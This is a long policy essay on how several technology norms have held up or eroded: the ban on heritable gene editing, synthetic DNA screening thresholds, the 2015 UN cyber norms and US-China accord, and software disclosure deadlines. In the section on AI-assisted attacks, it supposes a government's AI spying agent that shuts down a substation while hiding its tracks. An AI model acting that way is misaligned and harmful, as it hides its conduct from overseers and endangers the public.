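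Some scientists disagreed. In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of fixed length, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted one. In 2021 the World Health Organization's advisory committee published a governance framework. That year the ISSCR also moved the implantation of edited embryos from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", and *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that some critics saw this as a step towards allowing it. The third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

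### The companies now pursuing it

Three months later, the biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project. According to NPR (2025), it was the first to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) identifies two others with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. She started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin aims to show that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks.

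The safety condition is closer to being met than it was in 2015. Base editing, a newer method, changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, so it causes fewer accidental changes. A team from Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction reported that base editing worked in human embryos with high efficiency and precision. But Dieter Egli, a member of the team, told Undark that such tools "have not extensively been tested in the human embryo".

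Mosaicism is harder to solve. Editing often changes some of an embryo's cells and misses others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may be fine while the rest are not. In 2020 the American academies and the Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell before implantation.

Medical need is also weaker than the companies' publicity implies. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate, covering 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, concluded that heritable editing is only for enhancement. A society that might accept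 editing to prevent sickle cell disease could well refuse it for height or intelligence, which is why the 2015 statement called for consensus on each application.

The companies also face enforceable barriers. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration cannot review a trial. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR tools, forbids heritable use in its licences, so part of the norm is now a contract term. Neither barrier applies everywhere, and Preventive has looked at sites abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*.

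### Did the breach weaken the norm?

He Jiankui's experiment probably strengthened the rule against attempting heritable editing now. Panke and Petersohn blame unpunished breaches for the erosion of norms, but this breach led to a prison sentence and a new criminal law. Eight years later, no other case is publicly known. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who spent six years on embryo editing in an academic laboratory, told Undark that he saw no sign of anyone trying to bring it into clinical use until 2025.

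But the Chinese state imposed the punishment, under Chinese law. If a company created gene-edited babies in a country with no such law, the summit's organisers could only issue another condemnation.

The breach did more harm to the conditions for lifting the rule than to the rule itself. After the organisers proposed a route to clinical trials, the discussion shifted from whether to edit heritable genes towards how to do it properly. A company can contribute to that discussion by running safety experiments, but those experiments cannot produce a societal consensus. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the norm is still fairly healthy, because the companies mostly say they will meet its conditions and do not claim they may ignore it. However, it is as unclear as it was in 2015 who would judge whether they had met those conditions. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing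 advances* (2026) reports that two bioethicists were still asking for standards backed by credible international oversight in October 2026.

### The dates for both norms

| Measure | 14-day limit, from 1979 | Summit statement, from 3 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | 42 years, in the ISSCR guidelines | 36 months, at the second summit |
| Time to bite | About 37 years | About 0 |
| First known breach | None known | Just under 36 months |
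| Weakening or withdrawal | 42 years, in the ISSCR guidelines; none in British law after 36 years | 36 months, when the consensus condition disappeared |

Each figure for the 14-day limit, except the one for British law, would be five years lower if counted from the Warnock report. The breach of the summit statement began some months earlier than the table shows, because the twins had already been born when the news became public.

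## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order genes online by sending the sequence to a company, which builds the DNA chemically and ships it to them. Since the 2000s, many of these companies have voluntarily checked what each customer orders and who the customer is. This norm came to depend on a number, as the 14-day limit does. The number is the length of the shortest stretch of DNA that a company should be able to recognise as dangerous. Unlike the 14-day limit, screening costs the companies that do it money on every order, and they compete with firms that never accepted the norm.

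Screening starts with software that compares the order with databases of known sequences. If part of the order resembles a dangerous pathogen or toxin, an expert reviews it. The manufacturer may still fill the order, since people who develop vaccines and treatments have good reasons to request such DNA. The manufacturer also confirms the customer's identity and, for sensitive orders, asks what the DNA is for. *Biosecurity Screening*, a short account that the manufacturer Elegen provides for its customers, says that the company sorts every sequence into risk levels and verifies that every customer is a legitimate researcher.

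### The industry's protocol

In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later, a *Guardian* reporter bought a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome by mail order, after taking scientists' advice on how to keep it harmless. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), many companies at the time screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

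Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to make misuse less likely and to influence regulation before an accident or attack produced a bad law. They already had an example in a 2004 statute against making smallpox virus, which was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine. Manufacturers worried that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

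By 2009 the companies disagreed about how much checking they could afford. A group of mostly German firms wanted human experts to examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automatic comparison with a fixed list. Critics called it less effective than what many firms already did, and by September its backers had withdrawn it. On 19 November the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required expert review. Members had to screen every gene order and keep records for eight years.

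The consortium published a second version of its protocol in November 2017. By then members shared a database of regulated pathogens, and the new version required an update every year. An amendment in May 2020 recommended screening pools of oligonucleotides, the short strands that make up much of the market. The third version, in September 2024, brought the protocol closer to new federal rules.

### The government's number

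A US government working group had meanwhile chosen guidance over legislation, partly because officials could update guidance more easily as the science progressed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the guidance in October 2010. It asked companies that sold double-stranded DNA, the usual form for whole genes, to screen every order for any dangerous stretch of 200 letters or more.

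HHS's draft exempted orders shorter than 200 letters, a cutoff with little science behind it. Scientists at a meeting in January 2010 wanted no cutoff, while other commenters thought 200 was too short. HHS agreed that the figure was arbitrary and dropped the exemption, but kept 200 letters as the standard for detection. It left out oligonucleotides because they were harder to misuse and would be harder for their makers to screen, and it promised to keep monitoring the technology.

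A National Academies study that year found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. HHS therefore relied on lists of pathogens already regulated by law, and on length, which is easy to measure. Length is a proxy for danger in roughly the way that training computation is a proxy for what an AI model can do.

HHS promised in the guidance to review it regularly but set no date. The White House began a review in 2018, the year Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome many experts had thought too large to build. That review lapsed. HHS began another in August 2020 by requesting public comments, and published the revised guidance in October 2023.

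The new standard was 50 letters, and it applied to single- and double-stranded DNA and RNA. ASPR's official summary, *Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, explains that HHS also widened the definition of a "sequence of concern" to include harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. HHS added recommendations for makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

| Version | Shortest stretch covered | Who should screen | What had changed |
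|---|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol, 2009 | Every gene order | Consortium members | Companies sold genes online at falling prices |
| US guidance, 2010 | 200 letters | Makers of double-stranded DNA | Much the same |
| Industry protocol, 2017 | Every gene order; pools of short strands from 2020 | Consortium members | Customers bought short strands in large pools |
| US guidance, 2023 | 50 letters | Makers and resellers of DNA and RNA, makers of benchtop machines | Laboratories could print DNA, and scientists had built a large virus |
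| US framework, 2024 | 50 letters, from October 2026 | Suppliers of federally funded researchers | AI had become a biosecurity concern |
| US policy, 2026 | 50 letters | Suppliers of federally funded researchers, and the benchtop machines themselves | AI could design new proteins |

The written rules lagged far behind. The *Guardian* bought a 78-letter sequence in June 2006, but federal guidance did not cover purchases of that kind until October 2023, more than 17 years later. In October 2007, a policy study by the J. Craig Venter Institute and others identified benchtop machines as a point where governments could intervene, and the guidance first covered them 16 years later. Part of the delay was deliberate, since HHS considered short strands in 2010 and judged the risk too small to justify the trouble. The delay after 2020 is harder to call deliberate, because commenters that year broadly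 agreed on lowering the standard to 40 or 50 letters. HHS took another three years to recommend 50, and that standard will not be fully binding on anyone in the United States until October 2027.

Officials had chosen guidance because it was easy to update, but they left it unchanged for 13 years. The industry took eight years to revise its first protocol, which was also voluntary. Neither had a fixed deadline for reviewing its whole text, whereas the stem cell society re-examines its guidelines every five years.

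Research published in October 2025 found that some screening tools missed certain proteins designed with AI, and providers updated their tools in response. The updates required no change to the written norm, because neither the protocol nor the guidance tied companies to particular software. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect rules that rely on fixed lists of sequences to become obsolete quickly as AI improves. They prefer standards that test what a screening tool can detect, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing such standards.

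### From guidance to a funding condition, twice

The federal government's first screening requirement grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024), researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that attested to following the framework.

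The April version covered any sequence unique to a regulated pathogen. The final text, in September 2024, narrowed this to those pathogens' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and postponed the 50-letter standard until October 2026. Two agencies were supposed to work out how to test suppliers, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

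The funding condition was still due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, a new executive order on biological research reopened it. Epstein and colleagues describe the framework as rescinded, but the official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies "will revise or replace" it. Researchers were confused, and some told Epstein and colleagues that they thought the 2023 guidance had also lapsed.

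The new order called for stronger enforcement, so it was not an attempt to abandon screening. It gave agencies until August 2025 to produce a replacement, but the White House published it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The United States therefore had no settled rule for a year and a half, although it firmly intended to require screening.

The replacement is much stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the new terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening tools that NIST has verified, and NIST will also test the suppliers. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.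 The policy must be reviewed at least every four years.

The US policy on screening synthetic DNA orders is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress, and NIST's work depends on funding that is not guaranteed. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the money would arrive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting.

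In October 2024, Britain published guidance similar to the American version, and Mehta and Hopkins list it as voluntary. The European Union may go further than either country. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act*, proposed on 16 December 2025, would oblige every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever funds the customer. Mehta and Hopkins report penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue and expect adoption in 2027. But negotiations between the EU's institutions had not fully begun when the law firm Arthur Cox reviewed the proposal in *Bridging the Gap* in mid-2026.

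### How many companies screen

The five founders of the IGSC made 80% of synthesised genes in 2009, according to the trade publication GEN. In 2015 the Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance with the federal guidance was widespread. Large Chinese manufacturers, including BGI, later joined the consortium, although China has no national screening policy. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but Mehta and Hopkins say smaller ones did so inconsistently.

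These figures are mostly market shares, which make the norm look more widely followed than it is. A few large firms can account for most sales while many small ones do nothing, and protection depends on the least careful supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, instead set a goal based on the number of companies. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that they think the present figure is lower. There seems to be no reliable count of how many suppliers do so now.

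A company's statement that it screens orders does not show how well it screens them. A 2024 study based on interviews with 18 companies found that they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it, but that their methods and sensitivity varied. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested, 12 of them IGSC members, were willing to fill orders that the researchers considered hazardous. The consortium called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly.

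It is difficult to say who was right, because the industry had no agreed test of what screening should catch. A consortium working group called for one in 2024, but the body that grew out of it had not issued one by June 2026. The new federal policy gives that job to NIST.

### Should the law require it?

The main objection to screening has always been cost. The price of DNA fell, but the cost of expert review did not. A $50 review, for example, would be 5% of the price of a $1,000 order but half the price of a $100 order. The company must absorb that cost or charge more than a rival that skips the review. Shorter sequences also produce more false alarms, so each reduction in the minimum length for screening raises the cost further. Companies told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a markedly larger share of their costs.

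Some critics doubt that a mandate would achieve much. They argue that universities already oversee this research well enough and that misusing synthetic DNA takes practical skills a novice could not easily acquire. Others object to individual states making the rules. When Maryland considered certifying suppliers in 2021, a local technology association warned of a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, concede that large companies can bear the costs more easily and might shape the rules to keep small rivals out.

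Supporters of a mandate also base their case on firms that do not screen. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a legal duty would protect firms that already behave responsibly, because their less careful competitors would lose access to the world's largest market. The European Commission similarly argues for common rules because differing or absent national rules raise costs and leave competitors on unequal terms. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of legislation in June 2026, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

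Gronvall's position changed as the technology advanced. In 2010 she welcomed the voluntary guidance and argued against anything stricter, partly because she thought an official database of dangerous sequences would be too slow to keep up. By 2021 she was testifying in favor of Maryland's compulsory scheme.

The cost of screening is now more a reason for a mandate than against one. It gives a single company a reason to stop screening, but much of the disadvantage disappears if every competitor has to pay. The remaining disadvantage is against foreign competitors, which an American law could cover only when they sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and think that US rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep those customers.

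Making screening a condition of federal funding covers only part of the market for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government pays for 75% of American life-science research, but pharmaceutical companies are among the biggest buyers of synthetic DNA and can use their own money. A supplier with only private customers still has little reason to screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market, but neither has passed.

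### The dates on the four measures

| Measure | IGSC protocol, from 19 November 2009 | US guidance, from 12 October 2010 | US framework, from 29 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | 96 months | 156 months | 5 months |
| Time to bite | 0 | 0 | 0 for the technology, but the duty was due to start only after 12 months |
| First known breach | None undisputed; a disputed test after about 174 months | No clear date, since companies never formally signed up | None known |
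| Weakening or withdrawal | None known after 204 months | None in the 2023 revision; status unclear since 2025 | 5 months, when the list of sequences narrowed; reopened after 12 |

Nobody weakened or updated the guidance for 13 years, so it looks more durable than it was, but the technology outgrew it during that time. If the public comments of 2020 mark the point at which 200 letters had clearly become too long, the threshold was adequate for about ten years at most.

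## Rules for states in cyberspace: the 2015 UN norms and the US-China accord

The rules that governments agreed in 2015 for their own conduct in cyberspace contain no number and mention no particular level of technology. Technical progress therefore cannot make them outdated in the way it did the American guidance on synthetic DNA, which contained a number. States could already do what the rules forbid, and one state appears to have broken them within six months.

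Governments had discussed cyber security at the United Nations since 2004 in small Groups of Governmental Experts, which could issue a report only if every member agreed. The fourth group had members from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and reached agreement on 26 June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms", lettered (a) to (k).

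| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure |
| b | Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| d | Help each other to prosecute terrorist and criminal uses |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
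| f | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond when a state whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help |
| i | Protect supply chains and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
| j | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share the remedies |
| k | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own to attack |

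Norm (f), against damaging critical infrastructure, matters most because such infrastructure includes power grids and water systems. But it covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can also consider the norm irrelevant. Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. An intruder who only looks around a power company's network, or keeps a way in for later, has not damaged anything yet.

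The teams in norm (k) are the specialists who help victims during a cyberattack. Their protection resembles that of medics in war, and it runs both ways, since a state that used its own team for attacks would give others a reason to target it. Norm (j) is much softer. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, and the norm asks governments only to *encourage* reporting. (Security researchers have their own norms on how soon to publish a flaw.)

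### From the Ukrainian blackout to a permanent forum

The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers took over the control systems of electricity companies in western Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had got in with phishing emails, already an old technique. Ukraine blamed Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norms that June. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement.

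The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyberspace, including when a state may respond to a cyberattack in self-defence. The dispute was not about the eleven norms. The General Assembly then created both a new expert group, which the United States wanted, and a working group open to all UN members, which Russia had proposed. The two groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and the expert group added guidance on how to carry out each one.

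A second open-ended working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Western governments wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms, while another group of countries wanted to keep developing new ones. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, the negotiators softened the language on additional norms and left a voluntary checklist of practical steps for further discussion. They also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed.

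The Global Mechanism has spent its first year mostly on procedure. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full plenary from 20 to 24 July. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that delegates adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027. The chair confirmed the leaders of two working groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries build the skills to protect it. Nicaragua and Venezuela objected that member states should choose the leaders themselves. The working groups were first due to meet on 7–11 December 2026.

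Governments have also kept out many outside experts, blocking 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Decisions also require consensus, so a state accused of breaking a norm could veto any finding against it. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned in April that consensus might lead to paralysis.

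The forum works in five-year cycles, each ending in a conference to review how the forum operates. States still have no fixed date for re-examining the norms themselves. EU Cyber Direct also points out that a permanent forum lacks the pressure of a deadline. The earlier bodies had to agree on a text before their mandates ran out, and that pressure produced most of what they achieved. The stem cell society's reviews every five years had a similar effect on the 14-day limit.

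### The accord on commercial theft

In September 2015, two months after the UN published the norms, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a much narrower promise. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable.

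The United States had put pressure on China before the accord. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that it was ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have spoiled Xi's first summit in Washington. Segal and Laskai describe in *A New Old Threat* how Beijing then sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. China later made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia.

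The accord also created a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Neither gave the two governments a way to verify that the theft had stopped.

Private companies supplied most of the public evidence on whether China was keeping to the accord. The American security firm FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. Segal and Laskai write that the number of break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

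MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* mentions intelligence officials who quietly agreed with FireEye that attacks had fallen. The most convincing witness is probably Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, because he acknowledged the drop while accusing China of breaking the accord. Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement* reports that in November 2018 he said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015.

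The theft may never have stopped completely. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Because navigation software has both military and commercial uses, such a theft could have been a clear breach of the accord or something it allowed. FireEye conceded that it could not classify such cases without knowing what happened to the data.

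### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord cannot have started it. The timing fits the indictments of May 2014 better. FireEye thinks American pressure, along with the publicity that security companies had given to Chinese hacking since 2013, may have led Beijing to reconsider its operations.

Another explanation is that Xi was bringing the hackers under control for his own reasons. He was centralising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, which would have included soldiers who hacked for profit. This explains why the fall started early. But Segal and Laskai also mention the creation of the Strategic Support Force, which took over the military's cyber units, and Xi set that up on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall.

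The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Segal and Laskai suggest that China was moving espionage from easily detected military units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. On that view, Beijing always meant to continue and only wanted to stop getting caught, so it conceded very little by signing. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out, because the company could count only the intrusions it or its customers detected.

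These explanations are compatible, and the accord probably contributed somewhat to the decline. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and activity stayed low for months afterwards. But China might have behaved the same way if it was holding back only while good relations with Washington were worth more to it than the stolen secrets. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, increased in 2015 as attacks on the United States declined.

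### The charges of breach

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state of sponsoring them, so the case did not establish a breach of the accord. The US trade office made that accusation in spring 2018, in the report that led to tariffs on Chinese goods. In July, however, the State Department was still "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

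Joyce made the official position clear on 8 November 2018, when he called China "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him as saying that China's behaviour had eroded "over the past year", which puts the start of the decay in late 2017. On 20 December the Justice Department charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, members of a hacking group called APT10. It said they had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said their alleged activity violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain also accused China of breaking its promise to London, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

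Joyce's date looks too late given the indictment, which describes intrusions by APT10 that lasted more than a decade, into 2018. The group had apparently kept operating throughout the period of good behaviour.

Technology had little to do with the decline of the accord. Relations between the two countries worsened, and the United States imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked Chinese telecommunications companies. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have concluded it had little left to gain from compliance. A promise based on reciprocity would be expected to fail this way. In December 2018, after the charges, the reporter Eric Geller quoted Christopher Porter, a strategist at FireEye, as saying that the agreement "definitely worked" but set a narrow norm that Beijing kept working around.

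### Are the UN norms dead?

One can easily argue that the UN norms are dead. Ukraine's grid was attacked right after the norms were adopted, and other attacks followed. On 13 July 2026, in a statement titled *Cyber / Russia*, the European Union accused Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) of sabotaging combined heat and power plants in Poland. The Red Cross told the July plenary that cyber operations in current wars were cutting off power and water and affecting medical facilities.

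The argument that the norms have survived is that governments still invoke them when they accuse Russia of malicious cyber activity. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), issued on the same day, called Russia's conduct contrary to a framework "which Russia has endorsed". NATO also accused Russia of disregarding agreed norms, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU imposes sanctions against Russian cyber war complex*. A week later, EU diplomats at the UN cited the norms on territory and critical infrastructure when they objected to Russia's use of criminals and activists as proxies.

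Neither argument is very good. Breaches show that the norms failed to stop particular attacks, but nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. And a government gives up nothing by accusing a rival of breaking a norm. It would be stronger evidence if a government criticised an ally for breaking one, or called off an operation of its own, though a cancelled operation would almost certainly remain secret. France's statement also shows how loosely governments can use the norms. Most of the French cases it lists are espionage against ministries and a defence research institute, which none of the eleven norms plainly forbids. The sabotage in Poland is a much better example of a breach.

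The UN norms have not eroded by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, because governments still call the attacks breaches and Russia has not claimed a right to sabotage power stations in peacetime. Russia wants a binding treaty, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association. Although states still accept the norms, there is little public evidence that the norms ever restrained a state that wanted to attack. They still serve as a standard for judging conduct, which is useful when 27 EU members have to agree on sanctions, but they are not reliable protection for a power station.

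The US-China accord held up better than the UN norms for a while, although it was also voluntary. It covered one kind of conduct between two governments, and the United States had credible sanctions ready. The UN norms cover a much wider range of state conduct, and no government or body has the job of responding to a breach.

### What AI-assisted attacks change

At the July plenary, delegates described AI as a tool that finds software flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and lets less skilled people carry them out. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

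If so, most of the 2015 text applies to them as well as it ever did. A state that blacks out a city violates norm (f) whether its hackers wrote the malicious code or had a model write it. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, argues that both technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the making of norms. Rivalry seems more important, since neither the Ukrainian attack nor the failure of the accord with China depended on new technology.

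AI makes two words in the norms harder to apply, "intentionally" and "knowingly". EU Cyber Direct warns that norms about human-directed conduct were not designed for the forms of autonomy AI introduces. Suppose a government sends an AI agent to spy on an electricity company and the agent, while trying to hide its tracks, shuts down a substation. The government could say that it never intended the damage, and norm (f) might then not apply. The word "knowingly" in norm (c) raises a similar problem. Once small groups can run attacks that used to need a state's resources, a government can more plausibly say it did not know what was happening on its territory.

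As attacks become easier, states will also have to rely more on the cooperative norms. Governments will have more requests for help to answer under norm (h) and more flaws to report and repair under norm (j). Many are not ready for this extra work. The Pacific island states, for example, told the plenary that they were still building the capacity to carry out the existing eleven norms and wanted to finish that first.

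States could clarify the ambiguous words by adding to the 2021 guidance, for instance by agreeing that a government is responsible for what its AI agents do. That would not require a twelfth norm, although the 2015 report allows for more norms. Digital Watch describes a debate among experts over whether new rules are needed for AI-powered operations and for "pre-positioning", which means gaining access to infrastructure now to disrupt it later. Pre-positioning, which has nothing to do with AI, seems to me the clearer gap.

 

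States' disregard for the 2015 UN norms has so far been a much bigger problem than advances in technology. The norms name no specific capability, so they set no threshold that new technology could exceed. But this also means that nothing in the text prompts governments to revisit it when attacks become easier.

### The dates on the four measures

| Measure | UN norms, from 26 June 2015 | US-China accord, from 25 September 2015 |
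|---|---|---|
| First revision | None after 137 months, though experts added guidance in 2021 | None known |
| Time to bite | 0 | 0 |
| First known breach | Just under 6 months, if the US charges over Ukraine's grid are right | About 30 months to the first official US accusation; just under 39 to the APT10 charges |
| Weakening or withdrawal | None after 137 months | No formal withdrawal known; by Joyce's account, compliance eroded from about 26 months |

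The dates given for breaches depend heavily on when governments chose to speak publicly about them. American prosecutors brought charges over the Ukrainian blackout almost five years after it happened, and the APT10 intrusions began before the accord.

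## Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Under the UN norms, governments should encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, but the norms set no deadline for making a flaw public. Security researchers set their own through a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) in private, waits a fixed number of days and then publishes the details. The deadline gives the vendor time to release a patch (a repair) before attackers learn of the flaw, and a reason to hurry.

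Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted the best-known deadline, 90 days, in 2014. It revised its policy four times by 2025 but always kept that deadline. In November 2026 it announced that it would cut the deadline to 30 days in stages, because AI had made it much faster to find and exploit flaws.

### From the vendor's timetable to a fixed deadline

Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) describes two older practices. Some researchers published everything immediately so that users could protect themselves. Most told only the vendor and let it fix the flaw in its own time, but Google complained that some vendors used this to delay repairs for years. Google's own researchers had also told only the vendor for over a decade. According to Project Zero's explanation of its policy (2019, last updated July 2025), many repairs took more than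 six months and some flaws were never fixed.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American clearing house for reports of flaws, had set a deadline much earlier. From 9 October 2000 it published flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, as Hernan announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000). In 2010 Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws.

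Publication seems to speed up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate that a vendor without a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was public. This estimate covers the effect of publication itself, but a deadline works only if vendors fear publication in advance. A deadline can also be too short, because the time allowed affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this trade-off.

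*Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014), published on 15 July 2014, promised that the team would log every flaw in a database where the public could later see how long the vendor took to fix it. Vendors had 90 days before the team disclosed a flaw, or seven if attackers were already using it. Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice, since CERT/CC allowed 45 and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

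### What Project Zero changed, and why

Google first revised its disclosure policy after a public quarrel with Microsoft. In January 2015 it published details of a flaw in Windows, according to Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015). It reportedly refused to wait two more days for Microsoft to patch one flaw (Threatpost, *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*). In February Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

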